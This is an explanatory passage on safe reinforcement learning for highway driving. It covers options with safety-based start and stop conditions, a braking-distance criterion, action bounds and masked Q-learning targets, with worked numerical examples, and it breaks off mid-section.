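# Safe options for self-driving cars: restricting when a learned manoeuvre may start and when it must stop

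## What is an option, and why would a driving agent use one?

In reinforcement learning, an option is a course of action that lasts one or more time steps and that a learning program picks as a single choice. In a lane change, for example, the program decides once, and several seconds of coordinated steering follow. Every option has rules for where it may start and when it ends, and a designer can write safety requirements into both. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) develops this idea most fully so far, for a simulated car on a three-lane highway.

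### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each short time step, it observes the current state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a numerical score. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats.

In De Cooman and Suykens's simulator, the state consists of the speed of the ego vehicle (the car that the agent controls), its offset from the lane centres, and the relative distances and speeds of the cars around it. An action is a pair of numbers that specify how much to change speed and how far to shift sideways. Lower-level motion controllers turn that pair into acceleration and steering. The reward consists of penalties for following too closely, driving at the wrong speed, drifting off the lane centre and failing to keep right, with an extra penalty for a collision.

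The mathematical model of this set-up is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so any history that matters has to be included in the state.

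A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. De Cooman and Suykens set it to 0.99, so a penalty 100 steps away weighs about 37% as much as the same penalty now.

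A value function gives the expected size of that sum. The state value v(s) is what the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows a given policy. The action value q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Action values are especially useful, because an agent that knows them for the best possible policy only has to pick the action with the highest one. Those best values, which carry a star, satisfy the Bellman equation:

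q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over chance. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Many learning methods gradually adjust a neural network's estimates of q until the two sides of the equation are roughly equal.

The agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the reward function, so it has to explore, which includes taking random actions to see what happens. Random actions are harmless in a board game but can be dangerous in a car, which is a large part of the reason to restrict the agent's choices.

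### The definition

Everything above happens one time step at a time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest extension of the framework that would admit longer courses of action. They defined an option as three things:

- an **initiation set** I, the states in which the option may start;
- an **option policy** π, which supplies an action at every time step while the option runs;
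- a **termination condition** β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends on arriving there.

Their example is opening a door. The initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, the option policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. The policy chooses each action based on the current state rather than replaying a fixed sequence of commands. During a lane change, for example, it can steer a little less if the car is already drifting in the right direction.

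De Cooman and Suykens simplify the third part by making the termination probability always 0 or 1. Each option therefore has a termination set, which contains the states in which it definitely ends. Their option for changing to the left lane, for instance, ends when the car is within 5 centimetres of its target line. It can also end for other reasons, including safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still uses the triple from the 1999 definition, with probabilistic termination.

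A single action a can also be treated as an option, usually called a primitive option, which may start anywhere, has a policy that always selects a, and ends with probability 1 after one step. A designer can therefore include one-step actions and long manoeuvres in the same set of choices. For example, the set can include both a lane change and emergency braking, which the agent should be able to reconsider at every step.

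### Two levels of control

An agent that uses options has two levels of control. A master policy chooses an option, and that option's own policy chooses an action at each step until the option ends. The master policy then chooses again. De Cooman and Suykens write the manoeuvres themselves, so in their design the agent learns only the master policy.

The master policy may not choose just anything. In state s it can select only from the available options, the ones whose initiation sets contain s:

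O(s) = { o : s ∈ I(o) }

The options available to a driving agent depend on the current state and change as the traffic changes. For example, a car already centred in the leftmost lane cannot choose a lane change to the left.

The master policy also faces a different kind of decision problem from the one above. Its choices last different lengths of time: one step for one option, perhaps fifty for another. The model for this is a semi-Markov decision process, in which each decision has a duration that may itself be random. Sutton and colleagues proved that a Markov decision process plus any fixed set of options, with each option running to its end, is always a semi-Markov decision process. The Bellman equation then needs one change:

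q\*(s, o) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ · max q\*(s′, o′) ]

The number k is how many steps the option lasted, s′ is the state in which it ended, and the maximum runs over the options available there. For k = 1 this is the earlier equation again. For a lane change of 50 steps with γ = 0.99, whatever comes after the manoeuvre carries a weight of about 0.61, so a slow manoeuvre has to earn its time. (De Cooman and Suykens actually use a variant, intra-option learning, that also updates the values at every step inside a running option.)

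When a car uses options, an observer needs to know which option is active, as well as the car's state, to predict or check its behaviour. For example, an ego vehicle straddling the line between two lanes will steer left if the active option is a left lane change and right if it is a right lane change, even from the same position and at the same speed.

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes two benefits of using options. The agent explores better because it tries out whole coherent behaviours instead of single actions. Credit assignment, which means working out which decision led to a good or bad result, is also easier because the agent has a few high-level choices to sort through instead of hundreds of small ones.

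Sutton and colleagues showed a benefit and a drawback of options in a toy problem, a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. When the agent planned with single-cell moves, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round of computation. With ready-made options for walking to a hallway, they covered the whole grid in two rounds. Agents with hallway options also learned to reach the goal much sooner, and were faster even on their first attempt. The experimenters then moved the goal to the middle of a room, where no hallway option leads. An agent that had only hallway options now did worse in the long run than agents that could also make single-cell moves.

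More generally, an agent restricted to a fixed set of options can do no better than the best combination of those options, which may be worse than what it could achieve by choosing single actions freely. This is a drawback in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in safety work the restriction is largely intentional, because the designer wants to rule out some behaviour. It can also rule out good behaviour.

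### Why driving suits options

Driving manoeuvres vary widely in duration. Li, Li and Ni (2021), in *Exploration of lane-changing duration for heavy vehicles and passenger cars*, measured 7,674 lane changes by passenger cars on German motorways. These took 5.70 seconds on average and ranged from 2.95 to 12.90 seconds, while heavy vehicles averaged about 6.2 seconds. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) found shorter averages for American drivers, 4.3 seconds on highways and 2.0 on local roads. De Cooman and Suykens designed their lane change to take about 5 seconds at top speed, close to the German average. Their speed options work in steps of 2 m/s, and a car accelerating at 2 m/s² completes one step in a second.

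A conventional agent with discrete actions has trouble combining long manoeuvres with quick reactions, because each of its actions must last exactly one time step. If the step is five seconds, long enough for a lane change, the agent can't respond to the car in front between decisions. The cars in Li and colleagues' data averaged 29 metres per second, so it would travel about 145 metres in that time. If the step is a tenth of a second, the agent can brake promptly, but a lane change requires fifty consistent decisions in a row, which an agent exploring at random will seldom make. Options solve this problem by letting each manoeuvre last as long as it needs to, while the option policy still acts at the shorter time step.

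### Discrete actions, continuous actions and options

Most driving agents in the literature use plain actions, either discrete or continuous. Discrete actions come from a fixed list. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which surveys work in the driving simulator CARLA, found lists ranging from fewer than 10 actions, such as "accelerate" and "turn left", to 190 combinations of steering and throttle. Continuous actions are numbers from a range, such as a steering value between −1 and 1.

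*Amortized Q-learning with Model-based Action Proposals for Autonomous Driving on Highways* (Mirchevska, Hügle and colleagues, 2020) describes the trade-off between a small fixed list of actions and continuous control. An agent learns quickly with a small fixed list, but lane changes of a fixed duration look unnatural in tight situations. Continuous control gives the agent the most freedom but requires far more good examples to learn from. The paper's compromise was an early use of options on the highway, in which the agent chose a gap in the traffic and a conventional trajectory planner drove the car into it.

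There is decent evidence that giving an agent fewer actions to choose from can reduce training effort. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) compared an agent with 22 combinations of steering and throttle against one with 10, whose steering choices were small adjustments to the current steering value. The agent with 10 combinations began to converge after about a million steps, roughly twice as fast as the other, and had a comparable success rate. Each action lasted only one step, so the result supports smaller sets of actions in general, not options in particular. Options do not always save training time. In De Cooman and Suykens's experiments, the plainest version with options learned more slowly than the continuous baseline.

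A simple set of options seems weakest in flexibility. If only one option can run at a time, the car cannot speed up while it changes lanes, as human drivers routinely do. De Cooman and Suykens propose two solutions. With combined options, one option controls speed while another controls lateral position. With hybrid options, the agent chooses a continuous speed adjustment at every time step and uses options only for lateral manoeuvres. Others have mixed continuous and discrete actions for similar reasons. *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that an agent with a single type of action struggles to be both flexible and steady.

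The clearest advantage of options is readability. An engineer watching a continuous agent sees a stream of speed and position targets and has to guess which manoeuvre they belong to. With options, the active manoeuvre has a name, and the engineer can check which one the master policy would choose in any traffic situation. The CARLA review reports a similar benefit across seven studies that use two levels of control, along with better sample efficiency and safety. However, those studies differ in their tasks, manoeuvres and low-level controllers, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

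Readable manoeuvres are also easier to constrain. With continuous actions, a designer often adds a penalty to the reward for each kind of bad behaviour, and De Cooman and Suykens note that this gets harder as the constraints multiply, especially for manoeuvres that take many steps. With options, the designer can rule out any manoeuvre that is predicted to be unsafe, and can stop one already under way as soon as a new prediction shows danger. But the master policy still commits the car to about five seconds of behaviour based on the traffic at the start, and other drivers can change what they are doing in that time. Can checks at the start and during the manoeuvre detect danger early enough for the car to respond?

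## How do start and stop conditions keep a manoeuvre safe?

De Cooman and Suykens base both conditions on one rule about braking. If two cars in the same lane brake as hard as they can, the one behind must be able to stop without hitting the one in front. A manoeuvre that would break this rule cannot start. Once a manoeuvre is running, the program checks the rule again at every time step and ends the manoeuvre as soon as the check fails.

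Start and stop conditions make safety a hard constraint, which the agent cannot trade against anything else. A penalty in the reward is only a soft constraint. The agent may still drive dangerously if other rewards outweigh the penalty, and early in training it has not yet learned that the penalty exists. De Cooman and Suykens also penalise close following in the reward, to encourage the agent to keep more distance than the hard limit requires.

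### The braking criterion

The rule about braking, written as a formula, is the braking criterion:

min( Δx, Δx + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b ) > Δx_safe

Here Δx is the gap between the two cars, v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leading and following cars, and b is the maximum deceleration of both. Δx_safe is the smallest gap the designer will accept.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the leading car brakes at full force until it stops, and the following car starts braking equally hard at the same instant. A car that decelerates at b m/s² from a speed of v m/s needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 75 metres when b is 6 and v is 30.

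Both cars lose speed at the same rate, so the difference between their speeds stays constant while both are moving. If the following car is no faster than the leading car, it never gains on it, and the smallest gap is the starting gap, Δx. If the following car is faster, it keeps gaining until it stops, which happens after the leading car has stopped. The smallest gap is then the final one, which equals the starting gap plus the leading car's stopping distance minus the following car's stopping distance. This is the second expression in the formula. The minimum of the two expressions covers both cases, so the program can calculate the smallest gap from the present gap and speeds with a little arithmetic, without simulating the braking.

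At the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proved a more general version in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The following car takes some time to respond, may accelerate during that time, and then brakes less hard than the leading car. The smallest gap still comes either at the start or when both cars have stopped. If the response time is zero and both cars brake equally hard, the paper's minimum distance becomes the braking criterion without the buffer Δx_safe.

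They also explain why it is enough to check whether the gap is safe now. As long as it is, the following car can avoid a collision by braking. If the car brakes whenever the gap becomes unsafe, and keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, it will not hit the leading car. It therefore doesn't need to predict whether the leading driver will brake.

The derivation depends on the assumption that both cars brake equally hard. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff analysed the same situation in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (2016), using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They showed that if the following car brakes harder than the leading car, the two can collide while both are still moving, even though the following car's stopping point lies behind the leading car's.

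For example, suppose the following car brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, and the leading car, 10 metres ahead, brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s. Their stopping distances are 56.25 and 50 metres, so the following car's calculated stopping point is 3.75 metres behind the leading car's. But the cars collide after about 1.4 seconds, because the following car is still moving faster than the leading car. Such a collision cannot happen if both cars brake equally hard. De Cooman and Suykens's criterion assumes equal braking and instant reactions.

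The idea is old. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic defines a safe distance as one that avoids a collision if the vehicle in front makes an emergency stop, but gives no number. Rizaldi and colleagues traced the formula with the two stopping distances to a traffic simulation model from 1981 and to several collision-warning systems.

They also measured how often human drivers followed the rule. Their data covered 45 minutes of traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101, with about 3.9 million data points. They assumed instant reactions and a maximum deceleration of 7.84 m/s² for cars and 6.86 m/s² for trucks and buses. In 99.74% of the data points, the gap met their version of the rule, which has no extra buffer.

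So a rule of this kind forbids very little of what drivers ordinarily do, and in some situations it seems too lenient. When two cars travel at the same speed, their stopping distances cancel out, so the rule allows any gap larger than Δx_safe. If Δx_safe is 5 metres, a gap of 6 metres is acceptable at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The penalty for close following encourages the agent to stay further back from the car ahead, but only the collision penalty in the reward discourages it from cutting in 6 metres in front of another car.

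### From the criterion to action bounds

The criterion tests whether a given situation is safe, but a controller needs a set of allowed speeds and positions to choose from. *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, 2022) converts the criterion into action bounds, which are lower and upper limits on a control action that the program recomputes for each state.

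The upper limit on speed comes from setting the second expression in the criterion equal to Δx_safe and solving for the speed of the following car:

v_u = √( v_L² + 2b(Δx − Δx_safe) )

Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 25 m/s, b is 6 m/s² and Δx_safe is 5 metres. At a gap of 35 metres, the ego vehicle may drive at up to 31.4 m/s. At 20 metres the limit falls to 28.4 m/s, and at 15 metres to 27.3 m/s.

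The program repeats this calculation for every visible car ahead that overlaps sideways with the ego vehicle, and keeps the lowest result. When the ego vehicle straddles a lane line, the limit therefore takes into account the leading cars in both lanes. Cars behind do not affect this limit.

Treating the other cars one at a time requires little computation, but it only works if the separate requirements never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule that also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind. A car with a braking vehicle in front and a fast one behind would then have to brake and accelerate at once. If every requirement is an upper limit on speed or acceleration, the lowest limit satisfies them all.

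To set the lateral bounds, the program looks for sideways positions that the ego vehicle could occupy without breaking the criterion. At each position, it checks every visible car that overlaps with that position. The ego vehicle must be able to stop in time behind any such car ahead of it, and must leave any such car behind it enough room to stop. In an example from the 2022 paper, the ego vehicle may move left, because the only car in the left lane is quickly pulling away, but not right, where a slower car is in the way.

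The bounds are the two ends of the nearest unbroken range of safe positions, made as large as possible. Because the range is unbroken, a car that starts inside it and heads for a target inside it passes only through safe positions. However, the method can represent only one range at a time. If a slow truck blocks the middle lane and the lanes on both sides are free, the bounds cover only one of the two safe ranges. De Cooman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest supporting several ranges in future work.

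There are two ways to keep an action inside its bounds. Clipping replaces a value that is too high or too low with the nearest bound:

clipped action = min[ max(a, a_L), a_U ]

Unlike clipping, which turns many different outputs of the agent's neural network into the same action, rescaling gives each output its own action. The network produces a number between −1 and 1, and the program stretches that interval to fit the current bounds, so 1 always means the highest value available at that moment. In one variant, an output of 0 always gives the same fixed value. If the bounds are −2 and 5 and the fixed value is 0, an output of 0.5 becomes 2.5 and an output of −0.5 becomes −1.

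In De Cooman and Suykens's hybrid design, the program rescales the agent's continuous speed adjustments. Inside options, it uses clipping instead. Readers can try both methods in dcbr's *State-dependent action bounds*, the public code for the 2022 paper's experiments with a pendulum and a simulated moon lander. The code does not include the highway simulator, which is proprietary.

### The safety check

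Every driving option has a target speed v_T and a target lateral position d_T. The safety check passes if both targets lie within the current action bounds:

Δv_L ≤ v_T − v ≤ Δv_U and Δd_L ≤ d_T − d ≤ Δd_U

In these inequalities, v and d are the ego vehicle's current speed and lateral position. The Δ terms are the lower and upper bounds on how much each may change.

The check uses a very simple prediction in which the ego vehicle instantly reaches its target position and speed, while the other cars keep their present speeds and distances from it. The program then applies the braking criterion to this predicted state and to the states between it and the present one.

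The speed limits above show how the check works. Suppose that the ego vehicle is doing 28 m/s behind the car that is doing 25 m/s, and that no other traffic is near:

- At a gap of 35 metres the limit is 31.4 m/s, so speeding up to 30 m/s passes the check.
- At 20 metres the limit is 28.4 m/s. Speeding up now fails, but the car may hold its speed.
- At 15 metres the limit is 27.3 m/s, and the present speed is already too high. Slowing down to 26 m/s fails as well, because the check includes the present state. Only the emergency option, which skips the check, is left.

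This simple prediction needs no model of how other drivers behave, and the program can compute it at every time step. But it leaves out the 20 metres that a car 4 m/s faster than the ego vehicle gains during a lane change, which takes about five seconds. De Cooman and Suykens note that an agent with a learned model of its environment could use that model to predict more accurately.

### The driving options

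De Cooman and Suykens define six options. In the table, "check" means the safety check.

| Option | Target speed | Target position | May start when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Zero, clipped to the bounds | Current position, clipped to the bounds | Always | After one time step |
| Maintain | Current speed | Current position | The check passes | After one time step |
| Speed up, slow down | One 2 m/s increment higher or lower | Current position | The check passes | The speed is within 0.01 m/s of the target, or the check fails |
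| Change lane left, change lane right | Current speed | Nearest lane centre on that side | The car is at least 5 cm from the target position, its speed is at least 3 m/s, and the check passes | The car is less than 5 cm from the target position, its speed is below 3 m/s, or the check fails |

The **emergency** option is the fallback. It slows the car as fast as possible and tries to hold the current lateral position. If that position is unsafe, clipping moves the target to the nearest safe position, and the car heads there.

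The emergency option has no start condition, so that the master policy always has something to choose. Without the emergency option, the car could reach a state where every option failed the check and the agent had no defined behaviour. The option lasts a single time step so that the car can return to normal driving as soon as another option becomes available. De Cooman and Suykens intend it only for emergencies and expect a more suitable option to exist most of the time.

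The **maintain** option keeps the current speed and position for one time step. It lets the agent wait, for example until a gap opens in the next lane. Unlike the emergency option, it is available only when keeping that speed and position is safe. When both options are available, they give the same lateral command and differ only in how they control speed.

**Speed up and slow down.** The 2 m/s increments are fixed so that the target speed stays the same throughout the manoeuvre. An option policy uses only the current state and has no record of the speed at which the manoeuvre began. If the target were always "current speed plus 2 m/s", it would rise as the car accelerated, and the car would never reach it.

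The lane-change options raise the same problem. If "left" always meant the lane to the left of the car's current lane, the target would jump one lane further as soon as the car crossed the line. De Cooman and Suykens avoid this by aiming for the nearest lane centre to the left of the car. Just after crossing the line, the car is still to the right of the new lane's centre, so the target does not change. This rule also means that a car that has drifted right of its lane's centre returns to that centre when it selects a left lane change.

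The minimum speed of 3 m/s, about 11 km/h, keeps a lane change from running indefinitely, because a car can move sideways only while it rolls forward. It also prevents the agent from starting a lane change in slow stop-and-go traffic.

The stop condition holds whenever the start condition does not, so a car may continue a lane change in exactly the states in which it could start one. Even a slight change for the worse ends the lane change if it would have prevented the car from starting it.

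### Three layers of protection

For each option, the designer excludes any state that fails the safety check from the initiation set and includes it in the termination set. The exception is that the emergency option may start in any state. There are far too many possible states to list in advance, so the program evaluates the start and stop conditions only for the car's current state, using the latest information about the traffic.

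The start condition removes unsafe options from the master policy's choices before a manoeuvre begins. Random exploration during training also chooses only from the remaining options, so it cannot pick one that has just failed the check, although it may still pick a bad one.

The stop condition applies while an option is running. Suppose the ego vehicle is speeding up from 28 to 30 m/s when the car ahead brakes, lowering the upper limit to 29 m/s. The check now fails because the target speed is above the limit, although the current speed may still be within it. The option ends, and the master policy chooses again from the available options.

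Clipping acts on each command that an option policy sends to the car's motion controllers. De Cooman and Suykens give a simple example of an option policy that uses it:

command = [ v_T − v, d_T − d ], clipped to the action bounds

For this policy, clipping changes nothing while the check passes, because the check passes only when the target is already within the bounds. Clipping matters most for the emergency option, the only one that can run after the check has failed. It also protects against an option policy that commands something other than its final target along the way, as the actual lane-change options do to spread the sideways movement over about five seconds for comfort.

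Repeating the check matters even more in the combined design, where a speed option and a lateral option run together. The program checks the speed option at the current position and the lateral option at the current speed, but it does not check the two targets together. The ego vehicle can therefore start to speed up and change lanes at the same time, even if the higher speed would be unsafe in the new lane. The program has to catch this in later checks. Once the ego vehicle overlaps the new lane, the cars ahead in that lane count towards its speed limit, and the speed option ends if its target is too high.

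### A lane change, step by step

In this illustrative example, maximum deceleration is 6 m/s² and Δx_safe is 5 metres. The ego vehicle is driving at 28 m/s and the agent is considering a change to the left lane. The only nearby car is in that lane, 40 metres behind and travelling at 32 m/s.

After the lane change the ego vehicle would be the leading car. Its stopping distance is 28²/12, or 65.3 metres, and the other car's is 32²/12, or 85.3 metres. If both braked fully, the gap would shrink from 40 metres to

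40 + 65.3 − 85.3 = 20 metres

This final gap, the margin, is well above 5 metres. The check passes, the lane change is available, and the master policy selects it.

The driver behind now accelerates steadily by 1 m/s every second, while the ego vehicle holds its speed:

| Time since start | Gap | Speed of the car behind | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40.0 m | 32.0 m/s | 20.0 m | The lane change starts |
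| 1 s | 35.5 m | 33.0 m/s | 10.1 m | It continues |
| 1.5 s | 32.9 m | 33.5 m/s | 4.7 m | It ends |
| 2 s | 30.0 m | 34.0 m/s | −1.0 m | The check would fail by a wide margin |

After two seconds the other car is 30 metres behind at 34 m/s, and the margin is −1 metre. A negative margin means the cars would collide if both braked fully at that moment. The program checks the margin at every time step, so it ends the option about half a second earlier, when the margin falls below 5 metres. If it checked only every two seconds, the option would end after the margin had already become negative.

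The margin shrank by 21 metres in those two seconds, but the gap shrank by only 10. The other 11 metres were lost because the car behind sped up, which lengthened its stopping distance from 85.3 to 96.3 metres. A check that measured only the gap would have missed more than half of the change in the margin.

The ego vehicle's speed matters just as much. At 30 m/s instead of 28, its stopping distance and the margin would each have been almost 10 metres longer. Only an agent with combined or hybrid options can speed up during the lane change to gain that margin.

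The example also shows a weakness in the start condition. Suppose the driver behind holds 32 m/s instead of accelerating. The gap still closes by 4 metres every second, and the margin falls below 5 metres after 3.75 seconds. The lane change would therefore end before its five seconds were up, even though nobody had done anything unexpected.

The start condition misses this because its prediction keeps the other car 40 metres behind. If the prediction had moved that car forward at a constant speed for five seconds, the predicted gap would have been 20 metres and the margin zero, so the lane change would not have started. In a case like this the start condition is too permissive, and the stop condition has to compensate. But by the time the stop condition triggers, the ego vehicle may be most of the way into the new lane, where abandoning the manoeuvre is not obviously safer than finishing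 it.

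## How does the agent learn when the permitted manoeuvres keep changing?

A lane change that is available now may be unavailable one time step later because another car has sped up. While a lane change is running, the master policy can't choose anything else. The agent's list of choices therefore keeps changing, and the program must apply the current list both when the agent chooses and when it learns from past choices. If the program applies the list only when the agent chooses, the car still avoids forbidden manoeuvres, but the agent can learn to drive badly.

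### Q-learning with a neural network

Q-learning estimates action values from experience. After each time step, the program computes a target from the reward r and the next state s′:

y = r + γ · max q(s′, a′)

This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, applied to a single observed step. The program then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [ y − q(s, a) ]

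The step size α is a small number. If α is 0.1, the old estimate is 5, and the target is 7, then the new estimate is 5.2.

A table can hold the estimates when there are few states. Traffic has far too many, so a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. In De Cooman and Suykens's design, the network takes the state as input and outputs the estimated value of choosing each option. The network is small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The program stores up to a million past steps in a replay buffer and repeatedly draws random batches of 64 from it. For each batch, it adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between estimates and targets.

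Two features make this training more stable. The targets depend on the network's own estimates, so they would shift with every adjustment to the network. The program slows this shift by computing the targets with a copy called a target network, which moves only 0.1% of the way towards the main network at each update. The targets also tend to be too high, because the maximum favours whichever option the network overestimates. The program therefore trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates.

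### Which options are available?

Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the same actions are available in every state, but with some extra notation the standard theory also covers sets of actions that vary with the state. A "mask" is a list of ones and zeros that marks each action as permitted or forbidden. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) point out that when the agent knows the mask, learning how the environment behaves is statistically the same problem as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

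Masking keeps every option in its usual place in the network's output and ignores the forbidden ones. Delavari and colleagues explain that this is better than shortening the list, because shortening it would renumber the remaining actions. Output 0 might then mean steering to −0.2 in one state and to 0.3 in another, and the agent could not learn a consistent meaning for it.

With options, the list also depends on what the car is already doing, because the master policy can use the set O(s) only when the previous option has ended. De Cooman and Suykens therefore define an extended availability set, which depends on both the new state s′ and the option o that was active on the way there:

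- O(s′, o) = O(s′) if s′ is in the termination set of o;
- O(s′, o) = { o } otherwise.

Suppose the ego vehicle is halfway through a lane change to the left. As long as the safety check passes and the vehicle has not reached its target, the extended set contains only that lane change. If a car behind speeds up and the check fails, the lane change ends and the set becomes O(s′), which might contain the maintain and emergency options, or only the emergency option if staying in the current position is also unsafe.

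During learning, the program evaluates the start and stop conditions again for the states in the replay buffer. If the conditions take a long time to compute, it can store the results in the buffer instead, which uses more memory.

### Removing forbidden options from the learning target

De Cooman and Suykens take their treatment of forbidden choices from Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*. That method removes forbidden actions both when the agent acts and when the program computes the learning target:

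y = r + γ · max q(s′, a′), with a′ limited to the permitted actions in s′

For example, suppose the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. In the next state, the network gives a forbidden option a value of 10 and the best permitted option a value of 6. The two possible targets are:

- with the forbidden option included: 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9;
- with the forbidden option removed: 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94.

The target of 10.9 includes reward that the agent can never collect. The error spreads because the program uses this inflated value to compute targets for earlier states. The agent then learns to seek out situations that look good only because of a manoeuvre it is not allowed to perform.

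More driving would not correct the mistake, because the agent never tries the forbidden option in that state and so never tests the estimate of 10. The network has only extrapolated that number from states where the option was allowed.

Kalweit and colleagues show the problem with a small decision tree. At an early fork, the agent chooses between an upper and a lower route. The upper route later splits into an unsafe branch with a return of 3 and a safe branch with a return of 1. The lower route is safe and has a return of 2.

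An agent without constraints takes the unsafe branch and gets 3. Safe policy extraction blocks unsafe actions only when the agent acts, so the agent still learns to expect 3 from the upper route. It takes that route, finds the unsafe branch blocked, and gets 1. If the program also removes the unsafe branch from the learning target, the agent learns that the upper route is worth only 1, so it takes the lower route and gets 2.

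On a highway, the upper route might be to close in on a slow truck to overtake it through a gap that the safety check always rejects. An agent with the wrong target would keep getting stuck behind the truck. It would obey the safety rule but drive worse than it needed to.

The corrected target also lets the agent learn to look further ahead than the safety check does. Suppose only the emergency option is available in the next state, with a value of 2. The target is then 2.98, well below the 6.94 in the earlier example, so the agent learns to avoid states that leave it with only poor options. This can partly make up for a start condition that is too permissive. The check may allow a lane change that usually ends early, but the agent can learn not to choose it if the consequences lower its reward.

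In *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) studied problems in which an outside process randomly determines which actions are available, even when the state is known. They showed that Q-learning remains sound when it uses the action sets the agent observes.

### Do hard constraints work better than penalties?

Kalweit and colleagues first tested their method on larger versions of the decision tree, with between one and ten tempting but unsafe branches. They compared it with ordinary Q-learning with a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. The constrained method needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy with one unsafe branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten. The constrained agent never had to consider the unsafe states, which the penalised agent had to discover by trial and error.

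They then trained agents to change lanes in the open-source traffic simulator SUMO. An agent could stay in its lane, move left or move right. These were ordinary one-step actions, not options, and a separate controller handled acceleration and following distance. The reward depended only on how close the car was to its desired speed. The other goals were constraints:

- **Safety:** a lane change had to be safe according to a prediction of the traffic, and the car could not leave the road.
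- **Keeping right:** the car had to move right when there was enough free space, and could not move left without a reason.
- **Comfort:** the agent could make at most two lane changes in ten seconds.

The comfort rule covers several future decisions, so checking only the next action cannot enforce it. The agent learned to predict how many lane changes its own policy would make over the next five decisions, or ten seconds. The program then removed any action with a predicted count above two.

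The experiment compared four methods. The first was the full constrained method. The second, safe policy extraction, applied the same constraints only when the agent acted. The third used reward shaping, penalising lane changes and driving outside the rightmost lane. The fourth approximated a Lagrangian method, which turns constraints into weighted penalties, by adding penalties for forbidden actions to the network's training loss.

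All four learned from the same 500,000 steps of random driving, with 2.5 million adjustments to the network. For each of the two penalty methods, the experimenters tried 50 random settings of the penalty weights, with half as many adjustments to save computing time. They chose the setting with the fewest violations among those that did not just make the car drive straight. The final results were averages over ten training runs, in traffic of 20 to 80 vehicles.

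Only the constrained agent satisfied every constraint at every time step. It also drove fast, and its results varied least between runs. The penalty methods gave inconsistent results, and the search for good weights produced either fast agents that broke many constraints or slow agents that broke few. Safe policy extraction did worst, because its agents did not change lanes in any of the ten runs.

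The failure of safe policy extraction is the most direct evidence for changing the learning target, because its agent had the same constraints and differed mainly in how it learned. The comparison with the penalty methods is harder to interpret. The shaped reward penalised every lane change, although the comfort rule allowed two in ten seconds, so the agent was learning a different rule from the one used to judge it. The Lagrangian approximation used fixed weights, whereas Lagrangian methods usually adjust them during training. The search for weights also blocked unsafe lane changes for both penalty methods, so its results concern comfort and keeping right, and provide little evidence about crashes.

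Kalweit and colleagues also trained an agent on recordings of human drivers on German highways, using about 20,000 steps, including some 5,000 lane changes. In simulated traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles, this agent performed as well as the one trained in simulation. The gap between the two was larger with 50 or more vehicles. This suggests that the method can learn from existing recordings without risky exploration, although it was tested only in a simulator.

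There is also a general reason to expect penalties to teach rules slowly. Reboul and colleagues argue that a penalty mixes a definite fact, whether an action is permitted, with rewards, which are noisy and have to be averaged over many attempts. Their work concerns problems in which checking an action is slow, such as testing a building design with long simulations, so the agent has to learn the mask as it goes. A driving agent doesn't have to learn the mask, because checking the braking criterion takes only a little arithmetic.

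*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) identifies another drawback of training without a mask, this time in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating their values. Training makes an action less likely in visited states where it is invalid. Because the network uses the same internal features for many states, the action also becomes less likely in unvisited states where it is valid. An agent trained in dense traffic might therefore become less likely to change lanes on an empty road. De Cooman and Suykens's agent learns values instead, so the result doesn't directly apply to it.

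### Updating once per option or once per time step

An option can last for many time steps, so the program also has to decide when to update its value. In option-to-option learning, it waits until the option ends. If the option started in state s and ended k steps later in state s′, the update is:

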